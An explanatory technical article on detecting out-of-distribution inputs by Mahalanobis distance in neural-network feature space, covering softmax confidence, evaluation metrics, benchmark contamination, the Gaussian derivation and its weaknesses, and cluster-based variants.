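# Detecting unfamiliar inputs by distance in a neural network's feature space: Mahalanobis scores and the effect of high dimension

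## Unfamiliar inputs, feature vectors and how detectors are scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognizing when a trained model receives a kind of input that its training data did not contain. An image classifier assigns every picture to one of a fixed list of classes, even if the picture belongs to none of them. A detector used alongside the classifier computes a single number for each input and flags the input if that number passes a threshold, so that the system can abstain or hand the case to a person. Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD). One large family of detectors takes the list of numbers that a network computes internally for an input and measures its distance from the lists typical of the training data. These distances, especially the Mahalanobis distance, work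 very well on some networks and poorly on others, partly because of how distance behaves when the lists have hundreds or thousands of entries.

For a classifier trained on ten animal species, including horses and sheep, a picture of a lorry is "far" OOD because it differs from the training pictures in content and in almost everything else. A picture of a donkey, an eleventh species, is "near" OOD because the donkey has fur and four legs and stands in the same sort of field. Near OOD is usually harder to detect. The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) separates the two by style. Near-OOD pictures differ from the training data only in what they show, while far-OOD pictures also come from a visibly different domain. That rule is hard to apply when the training data already cover a thousand varied classes. For that setting, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, grouped their test sets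 by how well detectors performed on them in practice, so "near" there means little more than "hard".

A pencil drawing of a horse is a borderline case because it comes from a different source than the photographs, but "horse" is still the right answer. Zhang and colleagues count such pictures as ID, and a detector that flags them scores lower in the version of their benchmark that includes them.

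### Why softmax confidence can stay high

The cheapest detector uses the classifier's own confidence. The last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the K logits s₁, …, s_K into probabilities that sum to one:

p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K))

The largest of these probabilities is called the softmax confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed a baseline that treats an input as suspect when its softmax confidence is low.

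This weakness arises because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a photograph of a horse yields a logit of 12 for "horse" and 7 for each of the other nine species. Since exp(5) is about 148, the confidence is 148/(148 + 9), or 94%. Suppose the lorry yields 2 for "horse" and −3 for each of the others. Every species fits far worse, but the confidence is still 94%, because subtracting 10 from every logit leaves the differences unchanged. Softmax therefore measures how well each species fits relative to the others, and can give high confidence even when none of them fits.

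Real networks do behave this way. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained a network on ten classes of everyday objects and animals. Its confidence averaged 95% on new pictures of those classes and 80% on photographs of house numbers. They also studied ReLU networks in general, whose units pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. They proved that, under a very mild condition, confidence tends to 100% as almost any input is multiplied by a growing factor α. Once α is large enough, the network acts as a single linear function on the scaled input, so the gaps between logits grow in proportion to α. The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit,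 so it does not apply directly to photographs, whose pixel values have a maximum.

Softmax confidence is nonetheless a better detector than this suggests, because detection depends on how images rank against each other, not on how high their scores are. An average confidence of 80% on house numbers is still useful if familiar pictures mostly score higher. In the results that Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu collected in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021), the unfamiliar image had the lower confidence in 75% to 99% of random pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, depending on the data and the network. They attribute this partly to deep networks learning to extract the features that tell the training classes apart. A lorry tends to produce those features weakly or in odd combinations, which often narrows the gaps between the logits.

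### Feature vectors and their geometry

Each layer of a network outputs a list of numbers. The list for one input is its feature vector, written z, and d is the number of entries. Most detectors in this family take z from the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits, and its entries are also called the pre-logit features. The logits are weighted sums of these entries, so z already contains whatever the classifier uses to choose a class. In SwinV2-B, an image model examined in *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), d is 1,024.

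With d = 2, one could plot each training picture as a dot on a plane. After successful training, the dots form ten clouds, one per species. The class mean μ_k is the average position of the dots in class k. The softmax layer divides the plot into ten regions with straight borders, and several of these regions extend to the edge of the plot. A picture of a lorry may land deep inside the "horse" region but far from any cloud, and softmax confidence will be high there. According to Pearce and colleagues, softmax can flag an unfamiliar input only if it lands closer to a border than nearly all the training data. A detector that models where the clouds are can flag an unfamiliar input anywhere outside them.

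"Away from the cloud" needs a unit of length, and clouds are rarely round. The variance of a feature is its average squared deviation from its mean. The covariance of two features is the average product of their deviations, which is positive when the two tend to rise and fall together. The covariance matrix Σ is the d-by-d table of all these numbers. Let both features have variance 5 in the horse cloud, with covariance 4 between them:

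Σ = [5 4; 4 5]

The cloud is then a long ellipse tilted at 45 degrees. Its axes lie along the eigenvectors of Σ, (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the variances along them are the eigenvalues, 9 and 1. The standard deviations are the square roots of these, 3 along the ellipse and 1 across it.

Two new points, at (2, 2) and (2, −2) relative to the horse mean, are both 2.83 units from it in ordinary distance. The point (2, 2) lies along the cloud, at 2.83/3 = 0.94 standard deviations, which is typical for a horse. The point (2, −2) lies across the cloud, at 2.83/1 = 2.83 standard deviations, where horses are rare. Whitening accounts for this difference by rotating the data so that the eigenvectors become the axes, then dividing each coordinate by the standard deviation along its axis. The cloud becomes round, with variance 1 in every direction and no correlation, and the two points are now 0.94 and 2.83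 units from the centre. The Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary distance after this change of coordinates.

### What a high score can mean

When a detector flags an input, the input may be unfamiliar, like the lorry. The prediction may also be likely to be wrong, which happens with ordinary horses in bad light. Or the classes may be ambiguous for this input. A picture of a horse beside a sheep, for example, has no single right label, even though the training data contain many examples of both animals.

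Hendrycks and Gimpel treated the detection of errors and the detection of OOD inputs as two related problems, with separate tests for each. Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, treated them as one problem with several levels of difficulty. At one end, a classifier declines doubtful images of known classes, and further along it has to reject classes it did not see in training. Later evidence favours keeping the problems separate. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, used photographs that human annotators had given several valid labels. The photographs came from ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand classes, so they were in-distribution by construction. Scores based on logits distinguished them from OOD images in only about 60% of pairs,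 where guessing gives 50%, because the scores were responding to ambiguity. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) likewise finds that the best measure for deciding when to withhold a prediction depends on the task's loss, and is not necessarily the one that best separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

A distance in feature space addresses unfamiliarity directly because it does not make classes compete. A large distance can still have other explanations, since an ambiguous picture can fall in the gap between two classes' clouds of features. Li and colleagues also stress that distance shows whether an input's features are far from the training features, not whether the input came from elsewhere. A network that never had to tell donkeys from horses may give both similar features.

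### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a detector has scored 100 ID images and 100 OOD images, with higher scores for less familiar inputs.

| Score | ID images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| below 10 | 80 | 10 |
| 10 to 20 | 15 | 20 |
| above 20 | 5 | 70 |

With the threshold at 20, the detector accepts 95 of the 100 ID images as familiar, but it also accepts 30 of the 100 OOD images, so its FPR95 is 30%. FPR95 is the false positive rate at a true positive rate (TPR) of 95%, where "positive" means accepted as familiar. Lower is better. Some authors instead report the true negative rate (TNR) at 95% TPR, which is 100% minus FPR95, or 70% here. The main tables of *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) use TNR, so a value of 90.8% there is equivalent to an FPR95 of 9.2%.

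AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. The table contains 100 × 100 = 10,000 such pairs. The 70 OOD images in the top band outscore the 95 ID images below them, which gives 6,650 pairs, and the 20 in the middle band outscore 80, which gives 1,600 more. In another 1,450 pairs, both images are in the same band. The table doesn't show which of the two scored higher, so each pair counts as half, adding 725. The total is 8,975, so the AUROC is about 90%, compared with 50% for random scores.

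The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same detector. For the network that averaged 80% confidence on house numbers, Hein and colleagues report an AUROC of 85%, which seems adequate, but an FPR95 of 78%, which means the detector accepted nearly four in five of the foreign images as familiar.

Papers also differ in which inputs count as positive. Zhang and colleagues call the OOD inputs positive, so their FPR@95, read literally, is the share of ID images that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. AUROC is the same under either convention.

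### The test sets

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of very small colour photographs, each with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 has six animal and four vehicle classes, while CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, from flowers to household devices. SVHN consists of house numbers photographed from the street. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, SVHN is far OOD and CIFAR-10 is near OOD. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) report that the best earlier AUROCs were about 99% on SVHN and 85% on CIFAR-10. They raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 96% by applying the Mahalanobis distance to a network first trained on a much larger image collection. They also reached about 96% when they tried to sort the images by eye.

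ImageNet is a harder test, with a thousand classes and 1.2 million training images. OpenOOD v1.5 pairs it with two near-OOD sets (SSB-hard and NINCO) and three far-OOD sets (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O). With ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, softmax confidence reaches an average AUROC of 76% on the near-OOD sets and 85% on the far-OOD sets. These scores are a baseline for later results.

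NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", exists because many of the older OOD sets contain objects from ImageNet's own classes. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets and counted those showing such an object. The share was 59.5% in Places, 41.6% in SSB-hard and 25.6% in Textures, compared with 4.9% in OpenImage-O and 2.5% in the iNaturalist plants. Some categories match an ImageNet class, as "hayfield" does with "hay". Other images happen to include an ImageNet object, such as the zebras among the "striped" pictures in Textures.

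Such contamination limits how well any detector can score. If 41.6% of the images in an OOD test set are really ID, a perfect detector with a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images will also accept about 95% of the mislabelled ones, giving an FPR95 of 39.5%. Its AUROC cannot exceed 58.4% + 41.6%/2 = 79.2%, because it can do no better than chance on the mislabelled images.

Contaminated test images also lower the scores of better models more. In one picture of a flying fox with oranges in the background, a strong network identified the oranges, an ImageNet class, with high confidence, and this counted as a failure to detect. A weaker network was scored as correct because it guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Places, the measured FPR95 of a vision transformer fell by 19.6 points with softmax confidence and by 26.3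 points with the Mahalanobis distance, so the contamination had obscured part of the difference between the two methods.

NINCO contains 5,879 images in 64 classes, all inspected by hand to remove any that showed an ImageNet object or left room for doubt. The classes show where a detector fails. The best combination of network and detector in the original evaluation, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, still accepted 98% of the pictures of Galápagos fur seals, which it tended to mistake for sea lions. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a larger hand-curated set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images in 637 classes. OpenOOD v1.5 retains Textures and a 980-category version of SSB-hard, so its ImageNet averages probably still understate how well good detectors perform, and a result on NINCO alone is the safer guide.

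## The Mahalanobis score and where it comes from

The horse example had one class mean and one covariance matrix. A network with many classes could have one of each per class, so a detector needs a rule for which to use. Kimin Lee and three colleagues, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed measuring distance from the nearest class mean and using a single covariance matrix for all classes. The score works on a trained classifier without retraining. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) still treats it as a widely used baseline, though one sensitive to the choice of features.

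### Computing the score

Fitting happens once, on the N training images.

1. Run every training image through the network and record its feature vector z_i.
2. For each class k, average the feature vectors of that class to get the class mean μ_k.
3. Subtract from each z_i the mean of its own class, giving a deviation e_i. The tied covariance matrix Σ is the average of e_i e_iᵀ over all N images.
4. Invert Σ.

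For a new input with feature vector z, the detector then does the following.

5. For each class, compute D_k² = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k).
6. Take the smallest D_k² as the OOD score.

Because step 3 subtracts each class's own mean, Σ describes the spread within classes and excludes the gaps between them. Lee and colleagues negate the result, which only reverses the ranking, so that a higher number means a more familiar input.

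Suppose d = 2 and one class is centred at the origin, with variance 4 along the first axis, variance 0.25 along the second and no covariance. The point (3, 0) has squared Mahalanobis distance 3²/4 = 2.25, and the point (0, 1.5) has 1.5²/0.25 = 9. The second point is half as far from the centre as the first in Euclidean distance, but twice as far in Mahalanobis distance, at 3 standard deviations against 1.5. If a second class has mean (8, 0) and the same variances, its squared distances are 5²/4 = 6.25 to (3, 0) and 8²/4 + 9 = 25 to (0, 1.5). Both points are still closer to the first class, so their scores stay at 2.25 and 9.

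The detector stores K class means and one d-by-d matrix, which together take the same space as K + d feature vectors. For the ResNet that Lee and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, with d = 512, that is about 267,000 numbers, or one megabyte at four bytes each. For SwinV2-B and the thousand classes of ImageNet, it is about 2.1 million numbers, or 8 megabytes. The training images can be discarded once the means and matrix are computed. Adding a class requires one more mean and an update to Σ, and Lee and colleagues used this to add classes to a classifier without retraining the network.

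Fitting takes one pass of the training set through the network, plus about N·d² multiplications for the covariance matrix and on the order of d³ for its inverse. The computation needed for scoring depends on how the program is written. The loop in *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mahalanobis*, from the open detector library pytorch-ood, multiplies by Σ⁻¹ separately for each class. This takes about K·d² multiplications per image, or about a billion for SwinV2-B on ImageNet. A program that whitens the class means in advance can whiten each new feature vector once and compute K Euclidean distances, which gives the same scores with about 2 million multiplications.

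### The distance as a sum over directions

The eigenvectors u₁, …, u_d of Σ have length one and stand at right angles to each other. Σ is the sum of the terms λ_i u_i u_iᵀ, where λ_i is the eigenvalue that belongs to u_i, so Σ⁻¹ is the sum of the terms u_i u_iᵀ/λ_i. Putting this into the formula for the distance gives

D² = (u₁ᵀ(z − μ))²/λ₁ + … + (u_dᵀ(z − μ))²/λ_d

Each term is the squared deviation from the mean along one principal direction, divided by the variance of the training features in that direction. The squared Euclidean distance is the same sum without the divisions. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, use this form to examine the parts of the score separately, since one can compute the sum over any set of directions.

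For the horse cloud of the previous section, the eigenvalues were 9 along the ellipse and 1 across it. A point at (3, 1) from the mean deviates by 2.83 along the ellipse and by 1.41 across it. Dividing each squared deviation by its eigenvalue gives 8/9 = 0.89 and 2/1 = 2, so the smaller deviation contributes more than twice as much to the squared distance. The imbalance can be much larger when the eigenvalues cover a wide range. A deviation of 0.1 in a direction with variance 0.0001 adds 100 to the squared distance, as much as a deviation of 20 in a direction with variance 4. An input can therefore get a very high score from directions in which the training features hardly vary.

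### Linear changes of the features leave the score alone

Replace every feature vector z by Az + b, where A is any invertible d-by-d matrix and b any fixed vector. The class means become Aμ_k + b and the covariance matrix becomes AΣAᵀ. The new squared distance is

(z − μ_k)ᵀ Aᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ A (z − μ_k) = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Aᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹ Σ⁻¹ A⁻¹A (z − μ_k) = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

which is the old one. This is a real advantage over Euclidean distance, because a classifier's predictions do not fix the coordinates of its features. A network with features Az and class weights (Aᵀ)⁻¹w_k produces exactly the same logits as a network with features z and weights w_k. Euclidean distances differ between these two networks, and Mahalanobis distances do not.

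This invariance also means that linearly rescaling the features beforehand cannot improve the score. Standardizing each feature, for example, leaves the score unchanged. The proof requires that every input go through the same invertible map. Dividing each feature vector by its own length does change the score, because the divisor differs between inputs. Dropping features also changes it, because that map has no inverse. In practice the invariance is not quite exact. The pytorch-ood code adds 0.000001 to each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix before inverting it, and this constant has a larger effect when the feature values are small.

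### The Gaussian argument

Lee and colleagues derived the score from an assumption about how features are distributed. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, and all classes share one covariance matrix, then the probability of each class given the features is a softmax of linear scores.
2. A neural classifier computes its class probabilities as a softmax of linear scores of its penultimate features.
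3. Therefore the penultimate features might follow Gaussian distributions with a shared covariance matrix.

Step 1 is a standard result about linear discriminant analysis (LDA), the classifier built on this Gaussian model. The density of class k at the point z is

p(z | k) = C exp(−D_k²/2)

where C depends only on d and Σ, and so is the same for every class. A small distance to the nearest mean thus corresponds to a high density under the best-fitting class. Expanding the square gives

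D_k² = zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹μ_k

Let π_k be the share of class k in the data. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class k given z is π_k p(z | k) divided by the sum of the same product over all classes. The factor C and the factor exp(−zᵀΣ⁻¹z/2) appear in every product, so they cancel. What remains is

P(k | z) = exp(w_kᵀz + b_k) / (exp(w₁ᵀz + b₁) + … + exp(w_Kᵀz + b_K))

with w_k = Σ⁻¹μ_k and b_k = −½ μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹μ_k + log π_k. This is exactly the form of a softmax layer.

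The quadratic term cancels because the classes share a covariance matrix. If each class had its own matrix, the term would remain, and the borders between classes would generally be curved. The constant C would also vary from class to class. As *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) points out, the distance alone would then no longer measure how well an input fits a class, and a detector would have to use the full log-likelihood.

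The derivation also shows that a distance can add to softmax confidence by including the term zᵀΣ⁻¹z, which appears in every D_k² but in none of the class probabilities. This term grows without limit as z moves away from the data in any direction.

### Why the conclusion does not follow

Every network with a softmax output satisfies step 2, even an untrained one with random weights. Since step 2 holds however the features are distributed, it is hardly evidence that they look Gaussian.

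Step 1 doesn't help either, because it runs in one direction only. The proof used the Gaussian shape to get a factor common to all classes, which then cancelled, and any other common factor would have cancelled just as well. Let h(z) be any positive function for which the densities below exist, and let

p(z | k) = h(z) exp(w_kᵀz − a_k)

where a_k is the constant that makes the total probability one. The class probabilities are again a softmax of linear scores with weights w_k, whatever h is. Zhang and Tan (2019), in *Semi-supervised Logistic Learning Based on Exponential Tilt Mixture Models*, set out the two-class case, which goes back to statistical work of the 1970s: the logistic model fixes the ratio of the two class densities and leaves one of the densities entirely open. Lecture notes from NYU have it in six words, "Many densities give same linear classifier."

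Suppose a single feature z follows an exponential distribution in two equally common classes, with density exp(−z) in class A and 2 exp(−2z) in class B, for z above zero. The log of the ratio of the two densities is z − log 2. Gaussians with variance 1, centred at 1.19 for class A and 0.19 for class B, give the same log ratio, so the two models agree on the class probabilities for every positive z. At z = 6, both give class A a probability of 99.5%. But about one member of class A in 400 has a value above 6 under the exponential model, compared with about one in 1.3 million under the Gaussian model. Whether a detector should flag z = 6 therefore depends on which model is true, and we can't determine that from the classifier's probabilities.

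### The evidence for Gaussian features

Lee and colleagues wrote only that the features "might" be Gaussian, and looked for experimental support. They classified each test image by its nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance and compared the accuracy with that of the network's softmax layer. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the two methods were about equally accurate for a 34-layer ResNet. They found this striking because classifiers that model the distribution of each class usually do worse than softmax when trained from scratch. They also drew a two-dimensional map of the CIFAR-10 test features, in which the ten classes formed clearly separate groups.

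The map is weak evidence that the groups are Gaussian, since separate groups can have any shape. The match in accuracy is weak evidence too, since accuracy depends only on which side of a border each point falls. Lakkapragada (2026), in *Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis*, ran LDA on simulated data from four non-Gaussian distributions. On all four, its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of that of logistic regression, the two-class form of softmax, so comparing accuracy would not have revealed that the Gaussian assumption was false. On exponential data, LDA scored 68.9% and logistic regression 69.2%. The false assumption did affect LDA's probabilities. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 5.8% for LDA and 2.5% for logistic regression.

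Penn State's *Connection between LDA and logistic regression* works through a similar case, in which the distribution of each class has two peaks. LDA misclassifies 23.15% of the test points and logistic regression 22.05%. These error rates are close to each other, but both are well above the 17.65% that the best possible border would give.

The match also has a rival explanation. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that when training continues after a network has learned its training images, the network converges to picking the class with the nearest mean in ordinary distance.

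Kamoi and Kobayashi object in particular to the shared covariance matrix. A softmax layer scores each class by the inner product of the feature vector with that class's weights, so the direction of the vector largely decides the prediction. Each class's features should then stretch out from the origin in a different direction, and a single covariance matrix cannot describe them all. They trained a digit classifier with only two penultimate features and found this pattern. They conclude that the original account of why the score works is mistaken, and look for the explanation in directions that matter little for classification.

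Later papers often dropped the "might" from the Gaussian assumption. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) calls the assumption "empirically validated" by the 2018 work, and *MahaVar* (2026) still presents the score as based on it. But the distance can be computed without it, from the class means and covariance matrix of any set of features, as long as the matrix has an inverse. The assumption is needed only to interpret the distance as a log-density and to predict how the distances of familiar inputs should be distributed.

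### How large the distance should be

After whitening, a Gaussian class has d independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. D² is the sum of their squares, so it follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. Each squared coordinate has mean 1. Its variance is 3 − 1² = 2, because the fourth power of a standard Gaussian variable has mean 3. Since the d terms are independent, D² has mean d and variance 2d.

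With d = 512, the squared distance from a familiar input to its own class mean should therefore average 512, with a standard deviation of √1,024 = 32. About 95% of familiar inputs should have a squared distance below 566. With d = 2, a fraction exp(−D²/2) of the class lies farther out than a point at Mahalanobis distance D. In the worked example, 32% of the class lies farther out than (3, 0), and 1.1% farther out than (0, 1.5).

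*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (2020) uses the law to turn distances into probabilities, with the logits as the features. These probabilities are only as accurate as the Gaussian model. The mean squared distance, however, is d even if the features are not Gaussian. Averaged over the training set, the squared distance to an image's own class mean equals the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ⁻¹Σ, which is always d. An average of 512 on the training images, when d is 512, is therefore no evidence about the shape of their distribution, but the variance of the squared distance does depend on that shape.

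Scores can be lower than the distances the law describes, because they use the nearest class mean, which isn't always the correct one. Software may also rescale them. For example, pytorch-ood sums the products of deviations without dividing by N and then halves the distance, so its scores must be multiplied by 2N before they are compared with d. This rescaling doesn't change the ranking of inputs or the AUROC.

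### The 2018 result and input pre-processing

Lee and colleagues tested each part of their method on the 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, using house numbers from SVHN as the OOD images. The strongest method they compared against was ODIN, a detector by Liang, Li and Srikant based on softmax confidence. ODIN alters the image slightly, then divides the network's logits by a constant before applying softmax.

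| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 89.88% | 67.53% |
| Mahalanobis, plain | 93.92% | 45.49% |
| ODIN | 96.65% | 13.45% |
| Mahalanobis with input pre-processing | 98.30% | 7.74% |

The plain score beat softmax confidence by four points of AUROC but did worse than ODIN, and nearly half of the house numbers were still misclassified as familiar. Kamoi and Kobayashi report the same 93.92% for this pairing, and 89.33% for Euclidean distance from the mean. Euclidean distance was thus no better than softmax here, and the gain came from rescaling by the covariance matrix.

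Input pre-processing changes the image before scoring it. The detector first finds the nearest class c. It then computes the gradient of D_c² with respect to the image x, which lists how fast the distance rises as each pixel value rises, and forms a new image

x̂ = x − ε · sign(gradient)

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by the same small amount ε, whichever brings the features closer to the class mean. The network then processes x̂, and the detector recomputes the score. This takes a backward pass and a second forward pass for each image. pytorch-ood provides it as a separate detector, with a default ε of 0.002.

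The step shrinks every distance, but it can still help tell inputs apart because the size of the drop differs from image to image. For small ε, the squared distance falls by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Suppose a familiar image has D² = 500 and a sum of 50,000, and an unfamiliar one has D² = 560 and a sum of 10,000. With ε = 0.002, the squared distances drop to about 400 and 540, so the gap grows from 60 to 140. If the unfamiliar image had the larger sum, the step would narrow the gap instead. Lee and colleagues justify the step by its effect on the results, which was large in this test.

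For those results, Lee and colleagues chose ε from eleven values using 1,000 validation images from each pair of ID and OOD sets, so the method was tuned on house numbers before it had to detect them. A deployed detector would not have such examples in advance. Zhang and colleagues criticize this practice, which was common at the time, and reserve separate OOD classes for tuning. Lee and colleagues also tried tuning without OOD images, using training pictures altered to mislead the classifier. The AUROC of their full method, which also combines several layers, then fell from 99.1% to 95.5% on this pair, and from 98.4% to 84.4% with CIFAR-100 as the training set. ODIN's AUROC fell further, to 86.5% and 72.0%. The plain score has no ε to choose, so its 93.92% does not depend on this tuning.

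### The plain score since 2018

In wider tests on everyday photographs, the Mahalanobis score no longer beat softmax confidence. For ImageNet, the table below compares the plain score with Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-50 softmax baseline, given earlier. For the CIFAR sets, they used an 18-layer ResNet and again averaged over several OOD sets in each group. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) reports comparable tests on medical images, where the order reverses.

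| Training data and OOD group | Softmax AUROC | Mahalanobis AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 88.0% | 84.2% | Zhang and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.7% | 89.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.3% | 58.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100, far | 77.8% | 69.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
| ImageNet, near | 76.0% | 55.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
| ImageNet, far | 85.2% | 74.3% | Zhang and colleagues |
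| Medical images, near | 55.9% | 63.2% | *OpenMIBOOD* |
| Medical images, far | 80.9% | 90.9% | *OpenMIBOOD* |

On near-OOD images for ImageNet, the plain Mahalanobis score is barely better than guessing. It is also less stable than softmax confidence. Over three training runs on CIFAR-10, their near-OOD AUROCs had standard deviations of 2.4 and 0.25 points, respectively.

The Mahalanobis score's performance can vary even within one application. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) applied the score to distorted recordings of electrical activity in the brain. The score detected resampled signals, shuffled channels and a changed reference electrode better than scores based on the network's predictions did. On recordings passed through a high-pass filter, which removes the slow waves, it did consistently worse than chance, so it tended to rate the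 distorted recordings as more familiar than the intact ones.

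## Distances to class means, cluster centres and stored examples

The Mahalanobis score measures distance from the class means. A detector could also measure distance from centres found by a clustering algorithm, or from the training examples themselves. Each choice makes a different assumption about the shape of the training data in feature space.

### One mean per class

A class mean is a good reference point if the features of the class form one compact cloud. Suppose instead that the horse pictures come in two kinds, whole animals and close-ups of heads. A network with d = 2 places them in two round clouds of 500 pictures each, centred at (−6, 0) and (6, 0), with variance 1 in every direction. The class mean is (0, 0), where there are no horses. The class variance is 1 + 6² = 37 along the first axis and 1 along the second. A lorry at (0, 0) gets a squared Mahalanobis distance of 0, the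 lowest possible score, while a horse at the centre of either cloud gets 36/37 ≈ 0.97.

A separate covariance matrix for each class would not help, because a point at the mean has distance zero under any matrix. A tied matrix is worse, because it also gives real horses large distances. If the other nine species each form a single round cloud of 1,000 pictures, the tied variance along the first axis is 1 + 36/10 = 4.6. The average squared distance to the correct mean is then 37/4.6 + 1 = 9.0 for horses and 1/4.6 + 1 = 1.2 for the other species. The detector will therefore tend to flag real horses and accept the lorry.

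Training a classifier for a long time tends to reduce such splits, because it draws each class together around its mean, an effect Papyan and colleagues observed and called neural collapse. The risk is greater when the labels are coarser than the differences the network picks up. In *SSD*, Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five groups, and then into two. Detectors that rely on labels became much worse at recognizing CIFAR-100 images as OOD. But the merged labels also changed what the network learned, so the class means may not be the only cause.

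In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) applied a standard normality test to the features of each class, and it rejected a Gaussian distribution for every class at the 5% level. With thousands of images per class, such a test can reject normality even when the departure is small, so the result does not show how much harm the Gaussian assumption does.

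### Cluster centres

When labels are missing or too coarse, an algorithm can group the feature vectors into clusters. The k-means algorithm starts with m provisional centres and assigns each feature vector to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. In the horse example, with m = 2, it would place the centres near (−6, 0) and (6, 0). With each cluster's own covariance matrix, the lorry's squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre is 36, compared with an average of 2 for horses.

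A Gaussian mixture describes the data by a weighted sum of m Gaussian densities:

p(z) = π₁ N(z; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_m N(z; μ_m, Σ_m)

The usual fitting procedure, expectation-maximization, resembles k-means with soft assignments. It computes the probability that each vector belongs to each component, then re-estimates every weight, mean and covariance matrix from the vectors weighted by these probabilities. The OOD score is −log p(z).

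A common way to choose the number of clusters, m, is to minimize the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is P log N − 2 log L for a model with P parameters and likelihood L on N examples. *GEM* (2025), a detector for software agents that operate phone, desktop and web interfaces, uses BIC to choose from one to ten clusters. Raising the maximum above ten made almost no difference to its results.

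The BIC penalty is steep in wide feature spaces. With d = 512, each extra component has 131,841 parameters, nearly all of them in its covariance matrix. On the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, adding a component lowers the BIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 713,000, or 14 per image. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020) describes the underlying difficulty that richer models have more parameters to estimate from the same number of training examples. BIC also rewards a model for describing the training data well, but that model may not be the best at separating OOD inputs.

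Using too few clusters leaves gaps like the one between the two horse clouds. With too many, each cluster has too little data, and its covariance matrix has no inverse if it has fewer members than the feature space has dimensions. If each image has its own cluster, the centres are the training examples.

Sehwag and colleagues built their detector, SSD, for unlabelled data. They trained a ResNet-50 by contrastive learning, which teaches the network to give two altered copies of the same image similar features and different images different features. They then scaled each feature vector to length one and grouped the vectors with k-means. An input's score is its smallest squared Mahalanobis distance to any cluster, computed with that cluster's own covariance matrix. The table compares the AUROC of SSD with that of the Mahalanobis score on a network trained with labels for equally long.

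| Training data | OOD data | SSD | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 94.9% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.6% | 55.3% |

The Mahalanobis score thus worked well here without labels. Using labels in the contrastive training raised the last figure only to 72.1%, whereas the softmax confidence of a small classifier on the same features reached 78.3%.

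These SSD results come from a single cluster. More clusters improved the AUROC in the first three blocks of the network but lowered it in the last block, which gave the best detection. A single mean for all the data probably works despite the two-cloud problem because the means of ten classes differ along at most nine directions, so an unfamiliar image can still stand out along the other 2,039 directions of a ResNet-50's feature space. The clusters may also have been poor. Sinhamahapatra, Koner and colleagues (2022), in *Is it all a cluster game?*, found well-separated clusters after contrastive training with labels but not without labels. They found no clear winner among the training methods, clustering strategies and distance measures they compared.

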